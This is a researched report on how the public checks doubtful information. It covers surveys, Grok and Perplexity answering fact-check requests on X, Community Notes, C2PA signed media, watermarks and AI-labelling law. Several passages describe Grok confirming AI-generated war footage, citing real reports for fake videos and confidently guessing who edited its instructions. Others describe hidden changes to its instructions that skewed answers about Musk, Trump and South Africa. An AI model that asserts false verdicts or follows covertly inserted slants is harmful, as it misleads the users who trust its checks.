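Younger people are almost as likely as older people to check with a news outlet. They are also more likely to use chatbots, social media and other users' comments, so they check a wider range of sources without bypassing institutions. Checking habits differ more by education than by age. People with little formal education are much less likely than graduates to choose news outlets, official sources or fact-checkers, but about as likely to choose a chatbot or somebody they know. Among the fifth of people who could not place themselves politically, 29 per cent did not know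 where they would check, and only 24 per cent would go to a news source. If people do turn to reputable institutions when in doubt, they may mostly be those who were already comfortable with them.

People who trust most news are also more likely to say they would check with a news source (46 per cent) than those who don't (34 per cent). The link is much weaker between countries, where differences in trust account for only about 4 per cent of the variation in how many people would check with news outlets (R² = 0.043 on the institute's chart), although around half of people in Denmark, Finland and Sweden would do so and fewer in France, Italy and Spain, where trust is lower.

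The closest later question, from 2026, covers only people who use chatbots for news. A third of them had asked a chatbot to assess how reliable a news source was, which is about 3 per cent of everybody. This use ranked highly in Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom is limited, and in Hungary and Romania, where few people trust the news. Where local institutions are weak, an AI assistant may be one of the few outside ways to check a source. Because the question covers what people had done rather than where they would go if in doubt, it cannot show whether the 2025 figure of 9 per cent has grown.

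### What people say and what they do

The Reuters Institute's *How the public checks information it thinks might be wrong* warns that people may overestimate how often and how thoroughly they check. For example, a quarter of people say they would use a fact-checking website, yet these sites have tiny regular audiences compared with news sites. Nielsen suggests that fact-checkers are more prominent in the public's mind than their size would imply. People may know about fact-checkers and think well of them without ever visiting their sites.

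In a survey by Pew Research Center (2026), a polling organisation, 82 per cent of American adults said that they at least sometimes did their own research to check the news. That could mean reading a court judgment or glancing at the first search result, in which case they are relying on whoever wrote that result to verify the news. In the European Union, data.europa.eu, the EU's data portal, reports that almost half of people cross-check a social media post with other sources when they are unsure whether it is disinformation. The figure does not show which sources they use.

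The 2025 question also counts people rather than checks, and the two counts can show different levels of concentration. Suppose that people who would use a trusted news outlet check one story a week there, while those who would use a chatbot check ten, because asking takes seconds. Among 100 people, the 38 who would use outlets would make 38 checks a week, and the 9 who would use chatbots would make 90. Researchers can detect this kind of difference in logs of the questions people put to chatbots, but not in a survey of usual habits.

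### A second survey in the United States

Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2016, with some changes of wording, how much they trust information from news organisations. Its *How Americans’ trust in information from news organizations and social media sites* (2025) reports that 56 per cent had at least some trust in national news organisations, down 11 points since March 2025 and 20 since 2016. Trust in local news organisations had fallen from 80 per cent in March to 70. By September 2026, trust in both had risen modestly among supporters of both parties and in every age group, according to Pew's *Americans’ Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen* (2026).

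The Digital News Report found that American trust in news fell from 30 to 25 per cent between early 2025 and early 2026. The survey dates can reconcile this with Pew's results, since Pew's sharp fall came between the Digital News Report's two rounds of interviews and its rise may have come after the second. Pew's levels are higher because having "some trust" in national news organisations is a much weaker claim than trusting most news most of the time.

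The best survey evidence that Americans now distinguish more between sources also comes from Pew Research Center. *Where Americans Get News Relates to How They Engage in Public Life* reports that trust in news organisations rose while trust in social media was virtually unchanged. A shift towards trusted sources would start this way, but this is one modest rise after a larger fall, and Pew measured trust in news organisations as a group, not whether a few had gained at the expense of the rest.

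### Why the trends cannot isolate synthetic media

An 11-point fall within months is hard to attribute to better image generators, which improved before, during and after it. Worldwide, trust in news held at 40 per cent for three years while generators were getting much better. Between 2015 and 2025, trust fell by 16 points in Britain and 15 in Germany, mostly before convincing fakes were cheap to make. Politics is an obvious alternative explanation. Only 15 per cent of Americans on the political right now trust the news, after years of politicians attacking the press.

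The question about concern also doesn't isolate AI, because it covers everything that people suspect of being fake. In 2025, 47 per cent of respondents named online influencers as a major source of false or misleading information, 47 per cent named national politicians and 32 per cent named journalists. The Reuters Institute notes that people often worry about stories they disagree with or consider biased, rather than stories that someone has made up. In 2026, concern rose by at least four points in every Western European market. The institute suggests deepfakes and low-quality AI content as causes, along with politically motivated misinformation and the social effects of the platforms.

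Platforms also change what people read without changing their opinions. The institute cites figures from the analytics company Chartbeat showing that visits from Google searches to more than 2,500 news sites fell by a third between November 2024 and November 2025. Publishers widely blame Google's AI summaries, which can answer a question before the reader clicks. A reader may therefore visit a newspaper less even though she trusts it as much as ever. If synthetic media were sending her back to the newspaper at the same time, the two effects could cancel out, and an annual survey would show no change.

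If a whole population reacted as readers in the *Süddeutsche* trial did to one short quiz, the share who trust the news would fall by roughly two or three percentage points. Trust fell by about that much worldwide in 2026, so synthetic media could have caused most of the decline or none of it.

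## AI assistants as fact-checkers on social media

Surveys cannot count the questions people ask chatbots, but many of those asked on the social network X are public. Since March 2025, anyone who doubts a post has been able to reply "@grok is this true?" Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers in the same thread, drawing on other posts and news reports. Researchers can collect the post, the question and the answer, and see whether anyone else corrected the post.

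In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied 169,137 of these exchanges from the first three months. About 18 per cent of users' messages asked Grok to verify something, and 37 per cent asked for other information. The median answer got 44 views and no likes, so few people saw it besides the person who asked.

Bobek and colleagues found that 76.8 per cent of users in their data asked Grok only once, and they conclude that adoption is widespread but shallow. The figure probably exaggerates how shallow it is, because they drew a random sample of Grok's replies, and a person who had asked twenty questions could easily appear in it once.

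### How Grok's answers compare with those of fact-checkers

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted the fact-checking requests that English-speaking users on X sent to Grok and to a similar account run by the AI company Perplexity. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, report that the newest version of that paper, from September 2026, counts 1,555,275 requests between February and September 2025, or about 7,000 a day.

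For that version, three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts. Grok 3, the model at the time, agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 per cent of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3 per cent of the time. The gap could be due to chance, so by this measure asking Grok was about as good as asking a second fact-checker. But because the fact-checkers disagreed with one another on about four posts in ten, agreeing with them is weak evidence that an answer is right.

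The February 2026 version gave a less favourable result. On 100 posts, the Grok account agreed with fact-checkers 54.5 per cent of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0 per cent of the time. Versions of Grok that the researchers reached through the developers' interface did better, so people who tagged the account may have received worse answers than xAI's models could give. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) reports that, in the same research, the two bots rated as true between 21 and 28 per cent of the posts that Community Notes, X's volunteer correction system, had marked as misleading.

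These answers change what people believe. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks shifted the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. This helps only when the answers are accurate. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) found that people believed true headlines less after an older model had wrongly called them false.

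Republicans were much more likely than Democrats to ask Grok, and Democrats were much more likely to ask Perplexity. In the survey experiment, reactions to a fact-check also split by party when people knew it came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. The bots were less partisan than their users. Both rated posts by Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often, so Republicans who asked Grok did not get fact-checks that favoured their side.

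The two bots gave the same rating to 52.6 per cent of the posts they both rated. For 13.6 per cent of those posts, one bot answered true and the other false. Wack and Warren had a Perplexity model judge the posts behind 600 requests that people sent to Grok in early 2026. Where the model could settle the claim, it agreed with 84 per cent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80 per cent of its "false" ones.

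### What people ask Grok to check

Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests, a random tenth of those people sent to Grok in January and February 2026. They excluded deleted posts and replies, which left 29,294 posts, and used another AI model to classify Grok's answers. Grok gave a true or false verdict on 19,042 of the posts and judged 51.4 per cent of those true.

The figure depends on Grok's own judgement, and about a quarter of the requests were rhetorical or contained no real question. Excluding those requests changes the share only slightly, to 53.2 per cent. If Grok is roughly right, people on X doubt accurate posts about as often as inaccurate ones. Among these doubters, rejecting something true, the harm behind the liar's dividend, would then be as common a risk as believing something false.

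Grok named or linked a source in only 30.4 per cent of its answers. Another 59.8 per cent referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8 per cent gave a verdict with no evidence. For about seven in ten answers, users therefore had to trust Grok or research the claim themselves.

Only about 5 per cent of the answered requests concerned whether an image or video was authentic, and these included cases of genuine footage with a false caption. Almost 90 per cent concerned whether a claim was true, and most of the rest concerned quotations. If synthetic media were the main reason people turn to Grok, the authenticity share should be much larger. A simpler explanation for Grok's popularity is that X lets users get a fast, free check by replying to any post.

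However, the figure probably understates questions about pictures. Wack and Warren searched for phrases such as "is this true", "is this correct" and "fact-check this", but not "is this real" or "is this AI", which are more natural questions to ask about a video. Someone who asks whether an airport is on fire may also doubt the video showing it, but the request would probably count as one about a claim. The sample also ended on 28 February, the day the Iran war began.

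Even at 5 per cent, the sample implies about 250 answers a day about whether pictures are authentic, from these search phrases alone. Synthetic media may also make people more doubtful of everything, including text, and the records cannot show why a person began to doubt.

### Errors on wartime footage

Demand for checking footage rises during war. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined about 130,000 posts that Grok made about the conflict over four days in June 2025. Nearly half dealt with misinformation and verification, including fake videos, old footage and unconfirmed reports.

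An AI-generated video that supposedly showed a wrecked airport in Tel Aviv was viewed 6.8 million times. Users asked Grok about it 353 times and received 312 answers. Before a Community Note appeared, 31 per cent of the answers confirmed that it showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Other answers placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the damage within the same minute. Two people who relied on Grok could therefore come away with opposite beliefs, whereas two readers of the same newspaper article would at least have read the same claims.

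Grok also vouched for an AI-generated video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, citing CBS News, *Newsweek* and CNN. Their reports accurately described the Iranian strikes, but not the video. A news search can therefore mislead a chatbot when someone fakes footage of a real event. Grok was more careful with a rumour that did not depend on footage, which claimed that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent and safe in Israel. People asked about it more than 170 times, and Grok consistently answered that it could not verify the claim.

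Grok made similar errors during the Iran war in 2026. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reported that Grok was producing and spreading false claims about the war while Musk was urging people to use it to check any post. RTÉ also found that mentions of Grok rose to 1.8 million on the first day of the war, from a daily average of 1.27 million.

Since February 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact has put questions to several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT just before publishing its own articles on the same claims. It found that models wrongly placed footage in Iran or Israel, identified AI-generated political banners as real and treated a fake council poster as official. The test is hard because the models cannot yet find Full Fact's article, but they also have no published fact-check to find when people ask about a new video.

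In another audit, NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news 35 per cent of the time, up from 18 per cent a year earlier. This result is bleaker partly because every claim in the test was false, so a chatbot that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. Renault and colleagues sampled posts that people actually queried, so their study better reflects ordinary use, though the audits are a better guide to the first hours of a crisis. AI companies have since replaced the models behind the 2025 figures.

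Checking a claim with a second AI assistant may not help. NewsGuard reported that in 2025 the Grok and Perplexity accounts on X both confirmed a false story that flight data showed Chinese planes carrying military aid to Iran.

Better evidence helps AI assistants check facts. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* calls a curated database the most promising way to improve automated checking. The airport video is a small example of this. After the Community Note appeared, Grok cited it 67 times in answers that called the video inauthentic, although some answers still said the video was authentic.

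### How a Community Note reaches the public

Community Notes began as a pilot in January 2021, when X was still Twitter. An algorithm, rather than staff, chooses which notes appear, and X publishes both the algorithm and the data.

1. A volunteer joins and rates other people's notes. According to *Auditing the Auditors* (2026), volunteers earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match the eventual outcomes.
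2. A volunteer with that right writes a note on a post, marks the post as "potentially misleading" or "not misleading", and adds an explanation with a source.
3. Other volunteers rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful.
4. The algorithm looks for agreement among raters who usually disagree, and gives the note a status of "Helpful", "Not Helpful" or "Needs More Ratings".
5. X displays a "Helpful" note under the post, provided that the note marks the post as misleading.

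The fourth step relies on a statistical model that Twitter's researchers published in 2022. In simplified form, it predicts each rating as

rating = average + rater's generosity + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The algorithm estimates viewpoints, along with the other numbers, by finding the values that best fit past ratings. It has no information about how volunteers vote. A note appears only if its quality score is high enough.

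As a made-up example, suppose that 100 people rate a note, 90 with a viewpoint of +1 and 10 with a viewpoint of −1. Helpful counts as 1, not helpful as 0, and the average rating across all notes is 0.5. If all 90 on one side find the note helpful and all 10 on the other do not, it has 90 per cent approval. But its quality is zero, because a slant of 0.5 explains every rating: 0.5 + 0.5 is 1 for the first side, and 0.5 − 0.5 is 0 for the second. A different note that three-quarters of each side find helpful has only 75 per cent approval, but its quality is 0.25, so it is closer to being displayed.

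This rule makes it hard for one faction to take over the system, and the notes that do appear seem to be good. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by X's engineers, reports that 97 per cent of the notes on COVID-19 and vaccines that Allen and colleagues examined were entirely accurate.

The drawback is that few notes are displayed, and those appear late. In Wack and Warren's study, 15.6 per cent of posts had a note of any kind, and 3.3 per cent had one that was displayed. The median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after somebody first asked Grok about the post, while Grok typically answered in 59 seconds.

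Agreement on notes is hardest to reach on the most divisive subjects. Renée DiResta, who studies online manipulation, built a bot that writes notes on election rumours. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026), she describes a false claim that officials had rigged the count against Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles. Professional fact-checkers quickly wrote about it, and people and bots submitted notes, but none of the notes won enough agreement to appear. NewsGuard examined false claims on X about the 2026 midterm elections and found that 93.1 per cent had no displayed note, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). Musk had shared some of those claims.

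A displayed note may also disappear later. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that after notes became visible to the public, ratings rose by 89.5 per cent for those that later disappeared, compared with 17.3 per cent for those that stayed up.

Community Notes cannot confirm that a post is true, because X does not display notes that mark a post as "not misleading". Volunteers wrote 2,981 such notes on the posts in Wack and Warren's study, and X displayed none of them. If people wrongly call a genuine video fake, a note can appear under their accusations but not under the video itself. Doubters can ask Grok and be told that the video is real, which is one reason to use it even when Community Notes is working well.

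### Whether Grok drew volunteers away

Grok might weaken Community Notes by giving people an easier way to get an answer. Zhou and Hou used data from the three months before Grok's launch to project how Community Notes would have developed without it. In the three months after the launch, note requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell significantly below that projection, according to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception. Renault and colleagues also saw a large fall in notes and suspected that chatbots were replacing them, but did not claim to have shown this.

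Grok may not have caused the fall in note-writing that followed its launch. The three months before the launch included a change of American president, and activity may have dropped as the news calmed down. The number of people writing notes had already levelled off at about 40,000 a month in 2024, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025). Indicator reported in 2025 that roughly 90 per cent of notes never appear, and volunteers may also have tired of writing them. X did not admit AI note-writers until September 2025, so they cannot explain the fall that spring, but they complicate every later comparison.

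Bobek and colleagues found that, after adjusting for the posts' popularity, posts with more questions to Grok were neither more nor less likely to receive a note request or a helpful note. This suggests that an answer from Grok does not stop volunteers from working on a particular post, but people may still have left the programme altogether because Grok made it seem unnecessary. Researchers could test this by comparing note requests during Grok's outages with those at the same hours on other days.

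Grok probably reduced requests for notes, since people who can get an answer in a minute have less reason to request a note that may never come. The evidence that it discouraged people from writing notes is weaker.

### X's own bots among the volunteers

X has since replaced much of the volunteers' writing with software. In November 2025, eight AI bots contributed about 10 per cent of notes, according to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025). Indicator found that by May 2026, eight AI contributors were writing half of all displayed notes. DiResta and two Indicator journalists then reported in *Briefing* (2026) that X itself ran the most productive of these contributors. Six accounts that use X's Community Writer software wrote 55 per cent of the notes rated helpful in September 2026.

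Note-writing was never evenly spread. The top 1 per cent of authors wrote 36 per cent of helpful notes from 2024 onwards, but they were hundreds of people, while one operator runs X's six accounts. If those accounts are counted as one author with a 55 per cent share, the effective number of authors cannot exceed 1 ÷ 0.55², or 3.3, however many other people write notes.

Miller and colleagues report that the daily number of helpful notes rose by 86 per cent between September 2025 and September 2026. If X's bots wrote 55 per cent of the new total, all other authors, including other people's bots, wrote 84 per cent of the old total (0.45 × 1.86), or about a sixth fewer helpful notes than a year earlier. Some of the drop may be because X's bots reach posts first.

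The volunteers still decide which notes appear, and Miller and colleagues stress that their software follows the same rules as any other AI writer. DiResta replies that X has advantages outsiders lack, such as free use of its own models and data. The software favours posts on which a note is likely to win approval, and withdraws notes that are doing badly. This saves the volunteers' time, but it also steers the software away from falsehoods on which the two sides will never agree.

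X's two checking systems are also becoming less separate. The Community Writer drafts its notes with Grok models, and questions such as "@grok is this true?" help determine which posts it considers. A note and a Grok reply under the same post may therefore come from closely related models, although people with differing views have approved only the note.

A note can also mislead people before anyone approves it. In October 2025, a draft note wrongly claimed that an MSNBC video of crowds at a protest in Boston dated from 2017. The note never became public, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz posted the claim, then deleted it, according to CJR.

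### Changes to Grok's instructions

A chatbot's answers depend partly on standing instructions that users do not normally see. In February 2025, users found that Grok's instructions included a line directing it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed this, blamed an employee and said the company had removed the line.

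In May 2025, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Musk had promoted similar claims, but xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification", according to The Sun Malaysia. When the AI expert David Caswell asked Grok who had made the change, it named Musk as the most likely culprit. That answer is only a guess, because a chatbot has no record of who edits its instructions. The incident shows that someone inside the company can change Grok's answers to all users without announcing it, but not that Musk ordered this change.

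Angie Holan, director of the International Fact-Checking Network, said in the same report that assistants could give biased answers after people changed their instructions. After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's instructions, which makes an unannounced edit easier to spot. The instructions do not show how xAI trains the model, which can influence its answers just as much.

By contrast, X can't easily alter individual results in Community Notes, because it publishes the system's code and data. This let Wack and Warren find the exact lines of code that prevent notes confirming a post from appearing on the site. X can still change the rules for everyone, but outsiders can see when it does.

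### One system, two camps or another source

People who ask Grok about posts seem mostly to use it in addition to existing sources. In Wack and Warren's study, 84 per cent of the queried posts had no Community Note, so for most of these questions people would otherwise have looked elsewhere or gone without an answer. Only a tenth of people worldwide use chatbots for news each week, and the records from X do not show whether those who asked Grok stopped reading newspapers.

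Those who ask Grok differ by party from those who ask Perplexity, but that doesn't prove the bots give two separate versions of the facts. The bots agreed more often than they contradicted each other. Many people also ask ChatGPT or Gemini such questions in private, where researchers counting posts on X cannot see them.

Concentration is clearer in who supplies the fact-checks. The company that owns X also develops Grok, sets the rules of Community Notes and now drafts most of the notes the public sees. Someone who distrusts Grok and waits for a volunteer's note will probably read one written by X's software.

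## Signed media and watermarks, and who controls them

People who ask Grok about a post, or wait for a Community Note, get a judgement after the post has started to spread. With signed media, the camera or program that makes a picture attaches a record of its origin at the start, and anyone can check it later. The main standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, which Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the verification company Truepic founded in 2021, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID*. The public sees the records under the name Content Credentials.

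### One photograph from camera to reader

Suppose a news agency photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that supports the standard. The camera first calculates a hash of the picture, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. It then writes a list of statements, called assertions. Two are compulsory (C2PA, 2025). One states what the signer did to the file, such as "created" or "edited", and the other uses the hash to tie the record to this picture. The camera may also add the time, place and lens model.

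The camera gathers the assertions into a "claim" and signs it with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should hold. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the private key made the signature, but can't tell from this whose key it is. So the camera attaches a certificate, in which a company called a certificate authority vouches for who owns the key. Web browsers use the same kind of certificate to check that they have reached a bank's real website.

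Certificates expire, so the camera can also send a hash of the record to a time-stamping authority, which signs and dates it. Years later, a checker can still see that the signature dates from a time when the certificate was valid. If the camera is offline, somebody can add the time-stamp later, as long as the certificate has not yet expired.

The photographer sends the file to an editor, who crops and brightens it. The editing program writes a new record that names the original photograph as an "ingredient", describes the changes and carries the program's own signature. The finished picture's history then has two signers. If the editor uses a program that does not support the standard, the history breaks, but the newspaper can attach a new record when it publishes. C2PA says people can still trust such a picture based on its latest signer. The reader then relies on the newspaper, much as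 she would with a printed photograph.

Social networks usually shrink the pictures that people upload, which can remove the record or stop it matching the file. A publisher can store a copy of the record online and hide a reference number in the picture as a watermark, so that a checker can look the record up. If there is no watermark, the checker can search with a fingerprint, a rough description of the picture that changes little when somebody resizes it. Fingerprints can match the wrong picture, so C2PA recommends that a person review the result. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Microsoft researchers advise against using fingerprints for results that need high confidence, but consider them useful to investigators who examine a file by hand.

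Finally, a reader opens the picture in a checker. The checker recalculates the hash, tests the signature and traces the certificate to the authority that issued it. It then looks for that authority on the C2PA trust list, which is published and names the authorities that conforming checkers accept. If the authority is listed, the reader can see who signed the picture, when, and what edits the record describes. If it is not, the checker will not recognise the signer, even if the signature is mathematically sound and the photograph is genuine.

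The result can also depend on which list the checker uses. C2PA started with an interim list and froze it on 1 January 2026 in favour of the official one. According to *Trust lists*, the Content Authenticity Initiative's guide for developers, the public Verify tool was still using the frozen list after that date. A company whose certificate came from an authority only on the new list could therefore sign a picture correctly, but Verify, the best-known checker, would not recognise the signature.

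### What a valid signature establishes

The record attached to the picture of the flooded street identifies a signer and shows that the parts of the file covered by the signature have not changed since it was signed. The picture may still show a flood from a different year or city than the caption claims. C2PA warns in its analysis of possible harms that a picture can carry a valid record and still be misinformation. A C2PA camera would have correctly signed Eugène Appert's staged pictures of the Paris Commune, though the record should have shown the heads he pasted on afterwards.

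According to *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a review by the American privacy research group World Privacy Forum, one standard description of a photograph in a C2PA record is "Digital capture sampled from real life". This would also be true of a staged photograph, but the experiments on AI labels suggest that many viewers would take it as confirmation that the event was real.

C2PA says that its system relies on viewers already trusting the signer. This works well when the signer is a broadcaster the viewer has watched for thirty years. But since version 2.0 of the rules, published in January 2024, the signer of a standard C2PA claim has to be a device or a program, not a person. Few viewers have an opinion on how carefully a camera maker guards its keys, so they need someone else to vet the company. Some of the trust viewers once placed in photographers therefore moves to the organisations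 that decide which products may sign.

### Who decides what

Several organisations could stop the flooded street from reaching its reader with a usable record.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| What a record contains and how checkers should read it | C2PA's steering committee and technical working group |
| Which certificate authorities count | C2PA, through its trust list |
| Which cameras, programs and checkers conform to the rules | C2PA's conformance programme |
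| Which products get a certificate, and at what level of security | Certificate authorities |
| Which pictures get a record, and what it reveals | Makers of devices and software, and users where the makers give them a choice |
| Which news publishers a checker can recognise | IPTC, a standards body for the news industry |
| Whether the record survives uploading, and how it looks | Social networks and other platforms |

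In September 2025, more than 300 organisations, institutions and individuals took part in C2PA, and its steering committee had 11 members. Adobe, Microsoft and OpenAI have seats on the committee. Any C2PA member can join the technical working group, which writes the rules by consensus.

C2PA opened its conformance programme in June 2025. To get a camera or checker on the approved list, a company signs a legal agreement with C2PA and supplies evidence that the product follows the rules. If the product signs pictures, the certificate authority also assesses how well the product protects its keys and writes a security level into the certificate.

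The IPTC keeps a separate list of verified news publishers and has to persuade the makers of checking tools to use it. The list began in 2024 with the BBC and CBC/Radio-Canada as trial participants and Truepic as the only certificate authority. The German broadcasters WDR and Deutsche Welle followed. The IPTC then added a second authority, GlobalSign, and began to accept any organisational certificate that meets C2PA's rules, which allowed the news agency Agence France-Presse to join. All five publishers are large organisations from Western Europe or Canada, and four are public broadcasters. The IPTC says it uses certificates to confirm who publishers are, not to judge their editorial positions. But the list is for "established" news organisations, so someone still has to decide which publishers qualify.

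None of these organisations controls the whole route. C2PA cannot make a social network display a record, and the network has no way to validate an unrecognised signature. A record reaches the reader only if none of them loses it. If five steps each worked 90 per cent of the time, independently, 59 per cent of signed pictures would reach a reader with a usable record (0.9⁵ = 0.59).

The trust list has the widest reach. If C2PA dropped a certificate authority, checkers that follow the list would stop recognising new signatures from every camera, program and newspaper that relied on it.

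### Watermarks and the spread of SynthID

When an AI model makes an image, a second program can add a watermark by changing some of the pixels in a pattern too faint for people to see. Because the pattern is part of the picture, it usually survives a screenshot, while any attached record is lost. A matching detector can later check whether the pattern is there. heise online's *Finally uniform AI labeling* reports that a watermark with a unique identifier can sometimes lead a checker back to a lost record. On its own, though, a watermark gives much less information about a picture's history than a signed record does.

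Anyone can write a program to check a C2PA signature using the published rules, the public key in the certificate and the trust list, but people mostly depend on tools run by Google or its partners to read Google's watermark, SynthID. There is a security reason to keep some control over watermark detectors, because a detector open to everyone can also help people defeat the watermark. The Microsoft researchers recommend extra safeguards, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before a company opens a detector to the public.

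SynthID, Google's watermark, spread well beyond the company in 2026. InfoQ (2026), a news site for software developers, reported in May that OpenAI, Nvidia, the South Korean internet company Kakao and the voice-generation company ElevenLabs had adopted it, and that Nvidia planned to use it in its Cosmos models. *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (OpenAI, 2026) announced SynthID for images from ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and OpenAI's API for developers, making OpenAI the first major rival to put Google's watermark in its output. OpenAI added audio on 31 July. By July, Apple was also a partner, according to *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026).

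OpenAI opened a public checker when it adopted the watermark. The checker accepts images, audio files and PDFs, and looks for C2PA records and SynthID. But it recognises only signals from OpenAI's tools, so an image from Google's generator produces no result. OpenAI said in May that it hoped to support checking across companies. OpenAI draws no conclusion when the checker finds nothing, because people can strip a record and other changes can destroy a signal.

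Google tested its detector with journalists in 2025 and has since opened it to everyone. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* lists Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao among the companies whose content the detector can now recognise, with Apple to follow. Google's detector can recognise OpenAI's pictures, but OpenAI's checker can't recognise Google's.

In a made-up example, 200 pictures are circulating, half of them real and half AI-generated. Of the AI pictures, 40 come from Google, 30 from OpenAI, 10 from other SynthID partners and 20 from companies that use a different watermark or none. If every watermark survived, OpenAI's checker would find nothing in 170 pictures, 41 per cent of them AI-generated. Google's would find nothing in 120, 17 per cent of them AI-generated. The broader detector is much more useful, so people have good reason to prefer it, and each new partner gives them another.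 This concentration makes checking more accurate, but it also makes people rely on one company to identify most of its rivals' pictures.

Other large companies have kept their own systems. Meta marks its images with a watermark called Content Seal, and TikTok's owner ByteDance combines C2PA records with its own invisible watermarks. The European Broadcasting Union compared the companies' detectors and found that each mostly detected only its owner's content (EBU, 2026). It also cites a Reuters test in July in which Meta's tool did not recognise some of Meta's own images after a common edit. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that its watermark should survive common edits, though heavy cropping could destroy the signal.

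Nvidia is also testing a detector for broadcasters, news agencies and content moderators. It looks for statistical traces of AI generation instead of a watermark, so it should work on videos from many different models. The EBU had mixed results with the demonstration version. Newsrooms need a detector more than the public does, so many of them could end up depending on this one.

The Microsoft researchers also describe "reversal" attacks, which make genuine media look synthetic or synthetic media look genuine. A politician could dismiss a real recording far more persuasively by pointing to an apparent AI watermark than by simply denying it. The researchers therefore suggest that public tools show only high-confidence results, meaning a valid C2PA record or a watermark that leads back to one, or at least separate them clearly from weaker ones. Forensic investigators would still have access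 to the weaker signals. This would probably reduce confusion, but experts would see information about a picture that the public could not.

### What the law now requires

Until recently, companies chose whether to mark what their models made. In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has required marking since 2 August 2026. Providers of AI systems must put machine-readable marks on synthetic text, images, video and audio, according to *AI Act update* by FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation. The law firm Cobalt says that systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, and that providers do not have to mark content already in circulation before August.

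Deployers, the people and organisations that use these systems, have a separate duty to disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest. The law therefore does not require a visible label on everything AI has made or edited, although some summaries suggest it does. Most of the marking is machine-readable, and readers learn of it only through a platform or a checker.

A late change to the Act left the dates in place. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) simplified several of the Act's rules just before August. It postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 but did not change the substance of the transparency duties, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a law firm's briefing. A company that breaks Article 50 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according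 to FEDIL. The European Commission adopted guidelines in July and published a voluntary code of practice. Google signed the code, but Massin, who heads its EU government affairs, warned that overlapping labels and legal disclosures could make it harder for people to get clear context.

California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text. Its first duties began on 2 August 2026, and a new law, SB 1000, changed them on 30 September. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes the changes. The Act used to apply only to AI systems with more than a million monthly users and now applies to any generative system that is publicly accessible in the state. Providers no longer have to offer users a visible label, but they must still embed a hidden disclosure in the content. It must include the provider's name, the system and its version,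 the time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. Providers must also offer a free tool for checking it.

SB 1000 allows a provider to meet this last duty with another company's tool. This makes sense for a small developer, who could hardly build a good detector alone. Now that the rules cover developers of every size, this option may also send more of the checking to a few suppliers.

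Other companies' duties take effect later. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) gives the timetable and the penalty, which is $5,000 per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation.

- From 1 January 2027, large online platforms must detect records of origin, show users what they say and let users inspect them. Websites that host AI models may not knowingly offer models that fail to embed the hidden disclosure.
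- From 1 January 2028, makers of cameras and recorders that they sell in California must let users include such a record, by default.

*California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), an announcement from the Governor of California, summarises one change as "prohibiting the deletion of a digital watermark". The text of the law on platforms, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), is narrower. It forbids large platforms from knowingly stripping records and signatures about how a file was made, as far as that is technically feasible. It does not require them to do anything about records that do not follow, or work with, widely adopted specifications from an established standards body.

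That exception could give whoever writes the specification a great deal of influence. The law does not name C2PA, but C2PA is the obvious candidate. If it qualifies, platforms will have to preserve and display records in its format but can ignore a rival format that few people use. A proprietary watermark might fall outside the duty. Companies that joined C2PA voluntarily would then be helping to write rules that others have to follow by law.

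### The case for a shared standard

The list of detectors in the EBU's comparison is a good argument for C2PA, because someone with a suspicious image would have to try Google, OpenAI, Meta and TikTok in turn and could still learn nothing. C2PA is a shared format, so one checker can read a signed record from any camera, editing program or AI company that uses it.

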